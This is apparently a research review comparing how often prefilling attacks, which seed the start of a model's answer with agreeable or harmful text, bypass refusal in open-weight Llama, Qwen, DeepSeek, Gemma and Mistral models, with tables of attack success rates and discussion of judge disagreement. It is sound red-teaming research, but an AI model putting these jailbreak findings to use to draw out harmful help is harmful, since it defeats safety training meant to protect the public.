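Struppek and colleagues report these rates on ClearHarm for Qwen3-Next Thinking, the variant with a reasoning stage. The five-try columns show best-strategy ASR and the 115-try columns show any-strategy ASR, each alongside the ASR without a prefill for the same number of tries.

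| Count | Five tries, prefill | Five tries, no prefill | 115 tries, prefill | 115 tries, no prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard alone | 87.7% | 1.7% | 95.5% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3Guard alone | 97.2% | 6.7% | 100.0% | 9.5% |
| Strict (both judges) | 32.4% | 0.6% | 75.4% | 0.6% |

With the strategy this judge rated most successful, 157 of the 179 requests (87.7%) got at least one answer out of five that the judge rated as detailed and likely to work. This supports the claim that prefills can draw strongly helpful text from this model, to the extent that one automated judge can recognise such text. It does not mean that 87.7% of answers were harmful, because a request counts as a success if just one of its answers does.

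Qwen3Guard's 97.2% covers more requests but supports a weaker claim. Qwen3Guard labels an answer as harmful without grading how much the answer would help, so the figure suggests how often the model can be led to write unsafe text but is little evidence of how useful that text is.

For 58 requests (32.4%), at least one answer passed with both judges. This strict count is the safest figure to quote for a single strategy. Struppek and colleagues describe it as a conservative lower bound, which is reasonable as a comparison between judges, but the real rate could be lower because both judges can wrongly accept the same answer. An attacker could also succeed more often by using all 23 strategies, which raises the strict rate to 75.4%.

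Each judge must have accepted many answers that the other rejected, so one judge being stricter doesn't explain the drop. If every answer that GPT-OSS-Safeguard accepted had also passed Qwen3Guard, the strict rate would equal 87.7%, and if every answer that Qwen3Guard accepted had also passed GPT-OSS-Safeguard, it would equal 97.2%.

The judges' disagreement matters most when comparing models. Qwen3-Next Instruct has a best-strategy rate of 88.8% by GPT-OSS-Safeguard, 99.4% by Qwen3Guard and 87.2% by the strict count. The Thinking variant is within about two points of Instruct by either judge alone, but 55 points apart by the strict count. Any claim that the Thinking variant resists single strategies much better therefore depends on how often the judges agree.

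Judges can also disagree when there is no attack. Without a prefill, Qwen3Guard flagged at least one answer by Qwen3-Next Instruct for 69.8% of ClearHarm requests, and GPT-OSS-Safeguard did so for 11.2%. Qwen3Guard's rate was also 69.8% for the best group of five tries, so it must have objected to something the model does regularly on those requests, rather than to rare answers found through many repetitions. Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement alone does not show which judge is wrong, and here the two are partly measuring different things. GPT-OSS-Safeguard might give an answer with some relevant background 2 or 3 out of 5, which is below the threshold, while Qwen3Guard flags the same answer as harmful.

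### Harmful reasoning that ends in a refusal

Part of the disagreement over the Thinking variant probably comes from answers that contain harmful reasoning but end in a refusal. The policy that Struppek and colleagues wrote for GPT-OSS-Safeguard counts an answer as a violation if it contains any useful harmful content, whatever warnings or refusals surround it. They gave Qwen3Guard no such instruction. In one published example, Qwen3-Next Thinking gives harmful guidance in its reasoning and then declines to help. GPT-OSS-Safeguard scored this answer 0.8, and Qwen3Guard labelled it harmless. Both judges counted another answer of the same form as harmful, so Qwen3Guard does not always ignore the reasoning.

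Counting such answers as successes makes sense for a downloaded model, since whoever runs it can read the reasoning. A study that scored only the final answer would record refusals and report a much lower rate. When these answers count as successes, the attack success rate doesn't distinguish a model that returns to refusing after it has given the help, as in this example, from one that never does.

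This makes judge error a particular problem for comparisons across generations. Newer releases more often have a reasoning stage, and the judges seem to disagree most on models that do, so their mistakes may distort the trend in a way that identical mistakes on every model would not. Struppek and colleagues read some of the answers and found a small number of errors in both directions, which they do not think affect the overall trends. That is some reassurance, but human labels for each type of model would give more.

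### What the judges do not check

A high score means that another language model rated the answer specific and workable. Struppek and colleagues did not check whether the answers were factually correct, because that would require sensitive expertise. They expect most harmful answers to be largely correct because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions.

This argument depends on the harmful answers being accurate, which remains an assumption. Souly and colleagues found that the attacks best at overcoming refusal also tended to make models less capable, even on ordinary exam questions. Prefilling may do less damage, since both Qwen3-Next variants kept all or nearly all of their accuracy on a set of mathematics problems under most prefilling strategies. But those results don't show whether a model's answers about weapons are accurate.

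The success rates also don't distinguish more detailed, useful answers from less detailed ones. Struppek and colleagues compared successful prefilled answers with answers from abliterated versions of the same models and had GPT-5.2 choose the more detailed one. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, it chose the abliterated model's answer 92.2% of the time.

The requests are mostly general questions that need little reasoning. Struppek and colleagues did not test the specialised technical problems that someone with a serious plan would face, such as how to carry out a particular conversion under particular conditions. They expect prefilling to work on these too, but acknowledge that success and quality may differ. A model can give a fluent overview of a dangerous subject and still get a critical step wrong, which a success rate on general questions would not reveal.

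## Small experiments on Llama, Mistral and Gemma

Researchers first measured prefilling in small studies of a few models each. In all of these studies, a prefill weakened refusal in every model tested, but the reported rates differed widely, sometimes for the same model.

### The first tests, on Llama 2 and Vicuna

Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) ran one of the earliest tests in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, where "priming" means prefilling. They tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and the same two sizes of Vicuna, a chat model based on Llama. Their requests came from AdvBench, a public set of 520 short harmful requests, each paired with an agreeable first phrase for the answer. Many later studies also use AdvBench because these phrases can serve as prefills.

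Vega and colleagues used 35 of the requests to prepare the attack and the other 485 to test it. They ran each request without a prefill, with the stock opening from AdvBench, and with a slightly longer opening that a Llama 2 base model generated for that request. They used Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe text, to judge the answers.

| Condition | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B |
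|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prefill | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Stock opening | about 20% | 22.9% | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| Longer opening | 66.2% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 85.8% |

The figure of about 20% follows from their statement that the longer opening succeeded 3.3 times as often as the stock one.

Without a prefill, Vicuna 13B was almost as safe as Llama 2 13B. With the stock opening, it gave harmful answers nearly four times as often as Llama 2. So even in 2023, a model's safety on requests without a prefill was a poor guide to how well it recovered from one. The longer opening barely raised Vicuna's rate of harmful answers, since the stock one already worked, but it more than doubled Llama 2's.

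The measured success rate depended heavily on the judge. One of the researchers also labelled the answers of Llama 2 7B by hand and found 35.3% harmful with the stock opening and 90.9% with the longer one. With the longer opening, Llama Guard missed about a third of the answers the researcher considered harmful, although the team had adjusted its instructions on a sample of such answers. Vega and colleagues suspect that Llama Guard gave too much weight to apologies. The researcher counted an answer as harmful if it gave substantial harmful content before backing out. This is a sensible rule for prefilling, but the hand labels come from a single person.

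Six months later, Qi and colleagues tested prefilling on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B as part of their analysis of shallow alignment. They used the first tokens of complete harmful answers as prefills instead of agreeable phrases, with GPT-4 as the judge. Without a prefill, none of Llama 2's answers were harmful and 2.1% of Gemma's were. With a prefill, Llama 2's rate ranged from 42.1% to 57.0% depending on the prefill's length, with a standard deviation of at most 2.5 points over three runs. In their main discussion, they give no separate figures for Gemma but describe the aligned models together as going from near zero to over 50%.

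Later work confirmed that Llama 2 refuses almost everything when asked directly but answers many of the same requests after a prefill. Estimates of how often small Llama 2 models answer after a prefill range from about 20% to 90.9%, both from Vega and colleagues, and the 23.0% in *Rethinking Deep Alignment* is close to the bottom of that range. Vega and colleagues also noticed that some successful answers were very general or possibly wrong. Struppek and colleagues did not check accuracy either, so that problem is still open.

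### Three models and three short prefills

Many studies with AdvBench requests prefill only the stock opening. *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested how much this choice matters. The study gave the first 100 AdvBench requests to Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, prefilling either the stock opening or one of two simple variants of it. Gemma 3 27B judged the answers. The combined figure counts a request as a success if any of the three prefills drew a harmful answer, so it is an any-strategy ASR with three strategies and one try each.

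Together the three prefills succeeded on 22% of requests for Gemma 7B, 90% for Llama 3.1 8B and 99% for Qwen3 8B. Without an attack, all three models refused more than 93% of the requests. Qwen3 was the least likely to comply with a plain request and the most likely to comply after a prefill.

With 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 31% for Gemma and from about 83% to 94% for Llama. Chance can't explain this gap. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis also ran the prefills on all 520 AdvBench requests, where Gemma's rate was 26.9% and Llama's was 87.7%.

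Repeating a request does not inflate these figures much either. The software always chose the most probable token, so a model without a prefill would give the same refusal each time.

The choice of prefill could reverse a comparison between two models. With the stock opening alone, the attack succeeded on 75% of requests for Llama 3.1 and 61% for Qwen3, so Qwen3 looked safer. But one of the variants reached 98% on Qwen3, and with all three prefills Qwen3 was the more vulnerable of the two. On Gemma, the three prefills together did barely better than the best one alone. The success rate from a single prefill is therefore a lower bound on what a simple attack can achieve, and the gap may be small for one model and very large for another.

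### Why Gemma 7B held out

Gemma 7B, a first-generation model released in February 2024, was the oldest of the three but resisted best. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis have no definitive explanation, but they found a clue in the answers. Gemma often went along with an agreeable opening and then switched to a refusal, sometimes so abruptly that the text stopped making sense. All three models did this occasionally. Gemma seemed to do it most and Qwen3 least.

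This behaviour is recovery, and it would directly explain the low rate, but the evidence for it is informal. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis did not report how often each model recovered, and the example they print comes from a different attack in the same paper. They also don't know what in Gemma's training produced the behaviour.

The prefills may also have suited Gemma badly. None of the three models naturally starts its answers like the stock opening, even when the request is harmless, and Dotsinski and Eustratiadis suggest that a model may be more likely to abandon an opening that is unlike its own writing. If so, Gemma's 22% is partly a result of how poorly the three prefills matched its style, and trying more prefills might produce a higher rate.

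The judge may also have lowered Gemma's rate, since it was a Gemma model itself and might score answers from its own family more leniently. No one has tested this by having a second judge score the same answers. This seems unlikely to explain the result, because the error would have to be very large. Llama Guard's verdicts on Llama 2 7B were about 25 points below the hand labels, and adding 25 points to Gemma's rate would bring it to only about 47%, still well below Llama 3.1's. But the 22% figure could be off by more than a few points.

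The results of Qi and colleagues suggest that the resistance was narrow. Their Gemma 7B was version 1.1, which may not be the version in the 2026 comparison, and it gave harmful answers more than half the time when prefilled with enough harmful text. One explanation that fits both studies is that Gemma 7B recovers well from a short phrase of agreement but much less well once the answer already contains harmful material. The studies also differ in requests and judges, so a proper test would give the same model both kinds of prefill.

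### Later Gemma releases

The clearest figures for the second generation come from the undefended baseline in a paper on defences by Zhang and colleagues, who found that Gemma 2 9B almost never refused after a 500-token harmful prefill. This does not mean the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time, since an answer without a refusal may still be useless.

A 500-token prefill contains several hundred words of harmful text, so it is a much harder test than a short agreeable phrase. Lyu and colleagues ran a more informative experiment here, inserting short harmful passages into a refusal, which usually succeeded against the same Gemma 2 model. Gemma 2 9B clearly does not resist harmful text in its own answer, but it is unknown whether it resists a short agreeable opening as well as Gemma 7B did.

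A partial literature search found no prefilling rate for Gemma 3, which these studies use only as a judge. For Gemma 4, the search found only Yang and colleagues' tests of one small version.

Tests without prefills give some idea of how refusal changed. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tested one model from each Gemma generation, using an automated search to evolve requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, into versions more likely to succeed.

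| Requests | Gemma 1 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| After the search | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |

The rates after the search are averages of three runs. Gemma 2's runs varied from 9.7% to 30.6%, so its small advantage over Gemma 1 is not meaningful. Gemma 3's runs all lay between 32.9% and 35.2%, higher than any run for Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, so it was easier to attack than either. The drop from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 was especially large for cybercrime, where the success rate fell from 83.3% to 1.9%.

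These figures do not measure recovery, and Qwen3 and Vicuna both show that a model can refuse plain requests and still fail after a prefill. But the figures do make it risky to assume steady progress when filling in the missing Gemma results. The four models also differ greatly in size, so the improvement in Gemma 4 may come partly from its 31 billion parameters as well as from its safety training.

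### Baselines for Mistral and Llama 3.1

Papers that test defences usually report the undefended model for comparison, but they provide little on Mistral. *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* (2024) included Mistral 7B v0.1, the company's first release, among nine models. It used AdvBench requests with two to eight prefilled tokens and scored the answers with both rules and a model. Its main finding on undefended models is that the Llama models can withstand the attack when the prefill is very short.

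Zhang and colleagues also tested Ministral 8B, a Mistral model from October 2024. They plot its refusal rates without giving numbers, but say that refusals from their undefended models in general fall to near zero as the prefill grows. Four other attacks, which change the request, succeeded against Ministral on an average of 98.0% of 50 AdvBench requests, compared with 76.5% for Gemma 2 9B and 47.0% for Llama 2 7B. They counted an attack as successful if no refusal appeared. Because changing the request alone works so often, Ministral probably has little refusal training for a prefill to bypass, which limits what a prefilling success rate could show about its recovery.

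The usable results for undefended Gemma and Mistral models are these. The last column gives success rates except where it says "refused".

| Model | Prefill | Judge | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (version 1.1) | First tokens of a harmful answer | GPT-4 | Over 50% at greater lengths | Qi and colleagues |
| Gemma 7B | Any of three short openings | Gemma 3 27B | 22% of 100 requests | Dotsinski and Eustratiadis |
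| Gemma 2 9B | 500 tokens of a harmful answer | Refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens | 0–1.3% refused | Zhang and colleagues |
| Ministral 8B | Up to 2,500 tokens of a harmful answer | Refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens | Near zero refused at greater lengths | Zhang and colleagues |

Llama 3.1 8B has more baselines, and they show how far results for a single model can differ. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports a 47.4% success rate after prefilling four tokens on 382 AdvBench requests. Without a prefill, 1.4% of the model's answers to the same requests were harmful. A version of Llama Guard, with human review, judged the answers without a prefill, but the description of the prefilling test does not name a judge. The 47.5% in *Rethinking Deep Alignment* is hardly independent confirmation, because the two papers have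 the same lead author.

The same paper by Bach and colleagues also shows that the choice of baseline matters. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B further on ordinary instructions, with no harmful examples and no safety measures, the four-token attack succeeded 78.4% of the time. Many downloaded models have had further training of this kind. Their defence lowered the rate to 63.0%, which is better than the retrained model's rate but still worse than that of the model Meta released.

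*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) seems to point the other way. In its tests on versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a generic prefill raised the success rate by less than ten points at best. But those versions carried extra safeguards, so the figures are not baselines for the released model. The tests also used the same kind of prefill for every request, and the Qwen3 results suggest that this can badly understate a model's weakness.

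### From single models to generations

Small studies are good for showing that an effect exists. Vega and colleagues raised the rate for Llama 2 7B from 0.4% to 90.9%, by the hand labels, with the same model, requests and rater for both figures, so only the prefill can explain the change. Comparisons between model families within one study are also fairly safe. Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B received the same requests and kinds of prefill, and their rates differed by 68 points.

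Comparing generations across studies is much less reliable, because the result depends on which figures one picks. Meta seems to have made large progress if one compares 90.9% for Llama 2 7B with 47.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, but to have gone backwards if one compares 42.1% with 90% for the same two models. All four figures are reported correctly, but they come from tests with different prefills, requests and judges.

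The most comparable results across studies come from prefilling the stock AdvBench opening, which succeeded on 35.3% of requests for Llama 2 7B and 75% for Llama 3.1 8B. The studies used different judges, and the older one tested 485 requests while the newer one tested 100. Still, the rater for Llama 2 counted answers as harmful even when the model later backed out, which should have raised the older model's figure. *Rethinking Deep Alignment* tested both generations in one set-up and also found the newer model weaker. Llama 3.1 8B probably recovers from prefills worse than Llama 2 7B, but this is one change of generation in one model family, at one small size.

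The three-model comparison could also mislead readers about whether prefilling has become easier with time. Success rates rise in order of release, from 22% for Gemma 7B to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B and 99% for Qwen3 8B. But each model comes from a different company, so the rise may only reflect differences in how Google, Meta and Alibaba trained their models. To separate the two explanations, a study would need to test several generations from each company with the same prefills and the same judge.

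The partial search found no such series for Mistral or Gemma. It also found no prefilling rate for any Mistral model released in 2025 or 2026, for Gemma 3, or for the larger versions of Gemma 4. Struppek and colleagues tested fifty models, but neither family was among their targets.

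## Do newer generations resist better? A comparison of fifty models

Newer releases of Qwen and DeepSeek often refuse plain harmful requests far more reliably than the models they replaced, but prefilling works about as well on most of them. Struppek and colleagues found this by testing several releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta with the same requests, prefills and judges. The main exception is the Qwen models that reason before they answer, which became harder to exploit, at least when both judges have to agree that an answer is harmful.

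### Fifty models, one procedure

FAR.AI published the study in February 2026. Of its fifty models, 21 come from Alibaba, 17 from Meta, eight from DeepSeek, two from OpenAI, and one each from Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The study includes no Mistral or Gemma models. Thirteen of the fifty are base models, so many of the chat models can be compared with a version that had no safety training.

Each model received every request in ClearHarm and StrongREJECT 115 times with prefills and 115 times without, which produced about 113,000 answers per model and more than 5.6 million across all fifty. Every model faced the same 23 strategies, so a difference between two releases cannot come from one having faced stronger attacks.

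For models with a reasoning stage, the main test placed the prefill at the start of that stage. For Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, Struppek and colleagues added a second test in which the model skipped its reasoning and answered directly. Each test has its own no-prefill baseline.

Although the study covers fifty models, they include only one change of generation, from Llama 3 to Llama 4, because the 2507 and 0528 releases are updates within a generation. The study has no Llama 2 model and no Qwen2.5 model from Alibaba, so it can't test whether Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 recover worse than their predecessors, as smaller studies suggest. Its newest DeepSeek model dates from May 2025, but DeepSeek lists releases of V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December of that year.

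### Allowing for different refusal rates

Subtracting the no-prefill baseline does not make two models fully comparable. If one already answers 80% of the requests without a prefill, prefills can add at most 20 points. One way around this is to look only at the requests that a model never answered harmfully in 115 plain tries and work out what share of them the prefills opened up. With $A_0$ as the any-strategy ASR without prefills and $A_p$ as the rate with them, this breakthrough rate is

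$$B = \frac{A_p - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

Without prefills, Qwen3 30B-A3B gave at least one harmful answer to 42 of the 179 ClearHarm requests. With prefills, it did so for 161. The prefills therefore succeeded on 119 of the 137 requests that had failed without them, or 87%. The true share could be slightly higher, because a few requests may succeed only without a prefill, which lowers the difference between the two totals.

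If a new release refuses more often but recovers no better from a prefill, its no-prefill rate drops and its breakthrough rate stays about the same. If it also recovers better, both rates drop. The breakthrough rate is a rough measure because it covers only the requests a model refuses without a prefill, which differ between models, and it means little when there are only a handful of them.

The table gives strict ASR on ClearHarm, in percent, for each older release and its closest successor in the study. The 115-try columns show any-strategy ASR, and the five-try columns show best-strategy ASR. "Direct" means the hybrid Qwen3 model skipped its reasoning stage.

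| Older → newer release | 115 tries, no prefill | 115 tries, prefill | Breakthrough rate | Five tries, no prefill | Five tries, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B → 2507 Thinking 4B | 31.8 → 1.1 | 92.2 → 69.8 | 89 → 69 | 14.0 → 1.1 | 74.3 → 25.7 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B → 2507 Thinking 30B-A3B | 23.5 → 1.7 | 89.9 → 77.7 | 87 → 77 | 11.2 → 1.7 | 53.1 → 28.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, direct → 2507 Instruct 4B | 15.6 → 1.7 | 94.4 → 85.5 | 93 → 85 | 8.4 → 1.7 | 83.2 → 77.1 |
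| Qwen3 30B-A3B, direct → 2507 Instruct 30B-A3B | 5.6 → 5.6 | 95.5 → 96.6 | 95 → 96 | 3.4 → 3.4 | 86.6 → 92.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, January → May 2025 | 74.3 → 14.5 | 97.8 → 95.0 | 91 → 94 | 38.0 → 8.4 | 87.7 → 53.1 |
| Llama 3 8B → Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4 → 93.3 | 97.2 → 98.3 | 74 → 75 | 57.5 → 67.0 | 92.7 → 93.3 |
| Llama 3 70B → Llama 3.1 70B | 80.4 → 81.0 | 98.3 → 98.3 | 91 → 91 | 45.3 → 36.3 | 94.4 → 93.3 |
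| Llama 3.1 70B → Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 → 78.2 | 98.3 → 97.2 | 91 → 87 | 36.3 → 33.5 | 93.3 → 90.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Scout | 78.2 → 49.7 | 97.2 → 96.1 | 87 → 92 | 33.5 → 27.4 | 90.5 → 90.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | 78.2 → 81.0 | 97.2 → 96.6 | 87 → 82 | 33.5 → 44.1 | 90.5 → 88.3 |

With 179 requests, chance alone could produce a gap of four or five points between two models with rates near 95%. In seven of the ten rows, the any-strategy rate with prefills moved by less than three points. In the other three, all Qwen models, it fell by at least three points.

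### Qwen3 and its 2507 update

The first Qwen3 models were hybrids, which could either reason before answering or answer directly. According to Nebius (2025), a cloud company that offers the models, the Qwen team then dropped the hybrid design and trained separate Instruct and Thinking models to get better quality from each. Qwen's release notes give release dates of 30 and 31 July for the 30-billion-parameter models and 6 August for the four-billion-parameter ones. Each hybrid therefore has two successors, a Thinking model that corresponds to the hybrid when it reasons first and an Instruct model that corresponds to the hybrid when it answers directly.

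The larger size gives the cleanest comparison. The label 30B-A3B means the model has about 30 billion parameters and uses about three billion of them for each token. This design is called mixture-of-experts because the model sends each token to only a few specialised groups of parameters, the "experts".

The Thinking models improved by the strict count. At 30B-A3B, any-strategy ASR with prefills fell from 89.9% to 77.7% (22 requests), and best-strategy ASR fell from 53.1% to 28.5% (44 requests). Both drops are too large to be due to chance. The breakthrough rate also fell, so the improvement went beyond ordinary refusal. The 4B model improved even more.

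Results on the other set of requests, StrongREJECT, support this only in part. For the 30B-A3B models, strict any-strategy ASR fell from 80.8% to 75.7% and best-strategy ASR from 42.8% to 35.5%, but either change could be due to chance. For the 4B models, the falls were again large, from 80.8% to 54.3% for any-strategy ASR and from 62.6% to 18.8% for best-strategy ASR.

How much the 30B-A3B model improved depends on the judge. Best-strategy ASR on ClearHarm rose from 86.6% to 90.5% with GPT-OSS-Safeguard alone, but fell from 94.4% to 71.5% with Qwen3Guard alone. Neither judge alone recorded an improvement in the any-strategy rate, which rose from 95.5% to 97.2% with GPT-OSS-Safeguard and stayed at 100% with Qwen3Guard. The strict rate fell by twelve points only because the two judges less often accepted the same answer.

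The most likely reason is that the newer model more often writes harmful material in its reasoning stage and then refuses in its final answer. The judges treat such responses differently, as they did for Qwen3-Next Thinking. If so, the strict count reflects a real change in behaviour, but the fall from 53.1% to 28.5% exaggerates how much less help the user gets. For the four-billion-parameter model, best-strategy ASR did fall modestly with GPT-OSS-Safeguard as the only judge, from 91.6% to 84.4%, so some of the improvement at that size does not depend on the choice of judge.

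Without a reasoning stage, the 30B-A3B model did not improve. Strict best-strategy ASR rose from 86.6% for the hybrid model answering directly to 92.2% for the 2507 Instruct model. The increase of ten requests could be chance, but it is not evidence of better recovery. Without prefills, both models had a rate of 5.6% over 115 tries. Results on StrongREJECT were similar, with strict any-strategy rates of 92.0% and 92.7%. The four-billion-parameter Instruct model improved somewhat, from 94.4% to 85.5% on ClearHarm and from 90.1% to 77.3% on StrongREJECT.

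A model's ordinary refusals may offer little protection against prefilling. The largest 2507 Instruct model has 235 billion parameters and no older counterpart in the study. Without prefills, by the strict count, it gave a harmful answer to one of the 179 ClearHarm requests in 115 tries each. With prefills, it gave harmful answers to 173 of them.

Qwen3-Next did not extend the gains. Its Instruct variant had a strict any-strategy ASR of 97.2%, slightly above the 96.6% of the 30B-A3B and 235B Instruct models before it. Its Thinking variant reached 75.4%, close to the 77.7% of the 30B-A3B Thinking model.

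Struppek and colleagues count Qwen3-Next Thinking as meaningful progress because its safeguards hold up better than those of earlier models against prefills that were not written for it. But when they wrote one strategy specifically for this model, strict best-strategy ASR rose from 32.4% to 54.8%. Some of the apparent gain in the newer Thinking models may therefore come from testing them with a fixed list of strategies that suits them less well, and an attacker can change the list.

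### DeepSeek-R1 at eight billion parameters

The gap between refusal and recovery is largest in DeepSeek's distilled models. DeepSeek released an eight-billion-parameter version of R1 in January 2025 and another with the 0528 update in May.

Without prefills, strict any-strategy ASR on ClearHarm fell from 74.3% to 14.5%. With prefills, it fell only from 97.8% to 95.0%, a difference of five requests. On StrongREJECT, the no-prefill rate fell from 73.5% to 5.4%, and the prefilled rate from 91.7% to 87.9%. The newer model therefore refused most harmful requests without prefills, but an attacker who tried all 23 strategies still succeeded almost as often as before.

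An attacker limited to one strategy would have seen a larger drop, with best-strategy ASR falling from 87.7% to 53.1%. The drop is again larger under the strict count than when GPT-OSS-Safeguard is the only judge, in which case ASR fell from 89.9% to 80.4%.

The January model builds on a Llama base model, whereas the May one starts from Qwen3 8B Base, according to LM Studio's *DeepSeek R1 0528 Qwen3 8B GGUF*. They are therefore not versions of the same model in the usual sense, and the drop in the no-prefill rate may be due as much to the new base model as to any change in DeepSeek's own training.

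A better comparison for the May model is Alibaba's own Qwen3 8B, because the study also includes the Qwen3 8B base model. The table compares the three, again using strict ASR on ClearHarm in percent.

| Model | 115 tries, no prefill | 115 tries, prefill | Five tries, no prefill | Five tries, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B base model | 97.2 | 100.0 | 42.5 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, with Alibaba's further training | 41.9 | 95.0 | 17.9 | 68.7 |
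| DeepSeek-R1 8B (0528), with DeepSeek's further training | 14.5 | 95.0 | 8.4 | 53.1 |

The base model answers almost everything if someone tries 115 times. Alibaba's training cut the share to 41.9%, and DeepSeek's cut it to 14.5%. With prefills, both trained models reach 95.0%, five points below the base model. The two companies' different training methods produced very different amounts of refusal in similar models, but no visible difference in how often a persistent attacker succeeds with prefills. The prefill results differ only in the five-try column.

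The full 0528 model complicates the comparison further. It has 671 billion parameters and its own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base (NVIDIA, 2025). Its attack success rate on ClearHarm was 83.2% without prefills and 99.4% with them. Only 30 requests failed without prefills, and 29 of those succeeded with them, so the 16-point increase understates the prefills' effect. In the five-try comparison, where the baseline is lower, prefills raised the rate from 53.6% to 96.1%.

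The small 0528 model refuses far more than the large one whose reasoning it learned from. Its refusals must therefore come at least partly from something other than copying the large model, perhaps the selection of training examples or the Qwen3 base model. The study's results are not enough to determine which. Given the gap between the two models, the label 0528 is a poor guide to how a model will respond to a plain harmful request.

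The January version of the full R1 was also not tested, so these figures don't show whether the update made DeepSeek's main model more or less resistant. DeepSeek's results compare two small models built on different base models and include one measurement of the large model.

### From Llama 3 to Llama 4

Only Meta's models allow a comparison across generations, and they show no improvement in recovery. Llama 3.3 70B, the last of the Llama 3 series in the study, had a strict any-strategy ASR of 97.2% with prefills. The two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, had 96.1% and 96.6%. Best-strategy ASR was 90.5% for Llama 3.3 and Scout and 88.3% for Maverick.

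Without prefills, Scout gave a harmful answer to 49.7% of the requests in 115 tries, far fewer than Llama 3.3 with 78.2%. Maverick gave one to 81.0%, slightly more than Llama 3.3. Ordinary refusal thus varied by more than 30 points even within one generation from one company. The choice of predecessor also matters. Compared with Llama 3.1 405B, which reached 67.0%, Scout still looks better, but Maverick looks clearly worse.

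Llama 3.1 8B, which refused almost every plain AdvBench request, gave at least one harmful answer to 93.3% of the ClearHarm requests over 115 tries, and to 67.0% even in the best group of five. This left only 12 of the 179 requests on which a prefill could produce the first harmful answer, which makes recovery hard to compare. The breakthrough rates of the two 8B models in the table are based on 12 and 19 requests, so they deserve little weight.

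Scores on StrongREJECT are further from the ceiling. In the five-try comparison, Llama 3.3 70B went from 14.1% without prefills to 75.7% with them, Scout from 13.7% to 80.2%, and Maverick from 14.4% to 76.0%. The three models were nearly equal without prefills and within five points of each other with them. On these requests, moving from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 made no measurable difference to either refusal or recovery.

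Comparing chat models with their base models is a stricter test of whether Llama's safety training has any effect once a prefill is in place. If it does, a chat model should give fewer harmful answers than its base model with the same prefill. The study tested both versions of seven Llama models, from one billion to 405 billion parameters, and in all seven the chat model had the higher strict best-strategy ASR on ClearHarm. The gap was small at 405 billion parameters (91.1% against 89.9%) and larger at one billion (87.2% against 60.9%).

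Chat training also teaches a model to write complete, well-organised answers, which the judges reward, while a base model given the same opening may ramble or drift off the subject. The higher scores of chat models therefore don't mean that safety training made them more dangerous, but whatever resistance it left behind was too weak to outweigh this effect. Qwen3 differs because its chat models with a reasoning stage scored well below their base models on this measure at four billion parameters and above (53.1% against 89.4% at 30B-A3B). When the same chat models answered directly, the difference nearly vanished (86.6% against 89.4%).

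Llama 3.1 8B probably also recovers worse than Llama 2 7B, so there is no sign of progress in recovery across three generations of Meta's models, although the evidence for the comparison with Llama 2 is weaker.

### Model size

Larger models do not resist prefilling better. Struppek and colleagues plotted any-strategy attack success rate against parameter count for five model families and found similar rates across most sizes. They infer that training matters more than size.

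The three sizes of Llama 3.1 illustrate this well because Meta released them together. Without prefills, strict any-strategy ASR on ClearHarm fell with size, from 93.3% at eight billion parameters to 81.0% at 70 billion and 67.0% at 405 billion. With prefills, it was 98.3%, 98.3% and 97.2%. On StrongREJECT, the rates were 80.5%, 42.5% and 29.1% without prefills, and 92.7%, 90.4% and 90.7% with them. Larger models refused more often without prefills, much as newer releases of Qwen and DeepSeek did, but size made almost no difference when the response was prefilled with a harmful start.

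Differences in size also make releases harder to compare. A company that replaces a small model with a larger one may report fewer harmful answers to plain requests even if its safety training hasn't changed. Pairs of equal size are therefore the strongest evidence. The Llama 4 rows are weaker evidence because no Llama 3 model in the study has the same size and design as Scout or Maverick, which each use 17 billion parameters per token.

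The original Qwen3 models, with their reasoning stage, had rates between 89.9% and 97.8% at seven sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size. The 2507 Thinking models are the main exception, with rates that rose with size. Their strict any-strategy ASR was 69.8% at four billion parameters, 77.7% at 30 billion and 84.4% at 235 billion, and on StrongREJECT it rose from 54.3% to 75.7% and then 86.3%.

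This does not necessarily mean that larger models are less safe. A four-billion-parameter model may write something harmful that is too vague or muddled to pass GPT-OSS-Safeguard's threshold, which would make small models look more resistant than they are. That explains only part of the rise on ClearHarm, though, because GPT-OSS-Safeguard's own any-strategy rates (92.7%, 97.2% and 97.2%) rose much less than the strict count. The rest of the rise comes from the two judges agreeing more often about the larger models.

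The other exception is Qwen3 30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which had a lower any-strategy rate than the slightly larger Qwen3 32B (89.9% against 97.8%). Struppek and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts designs may differ in robustness from dense ones, which use all their parameters for every token, and recommend further research.

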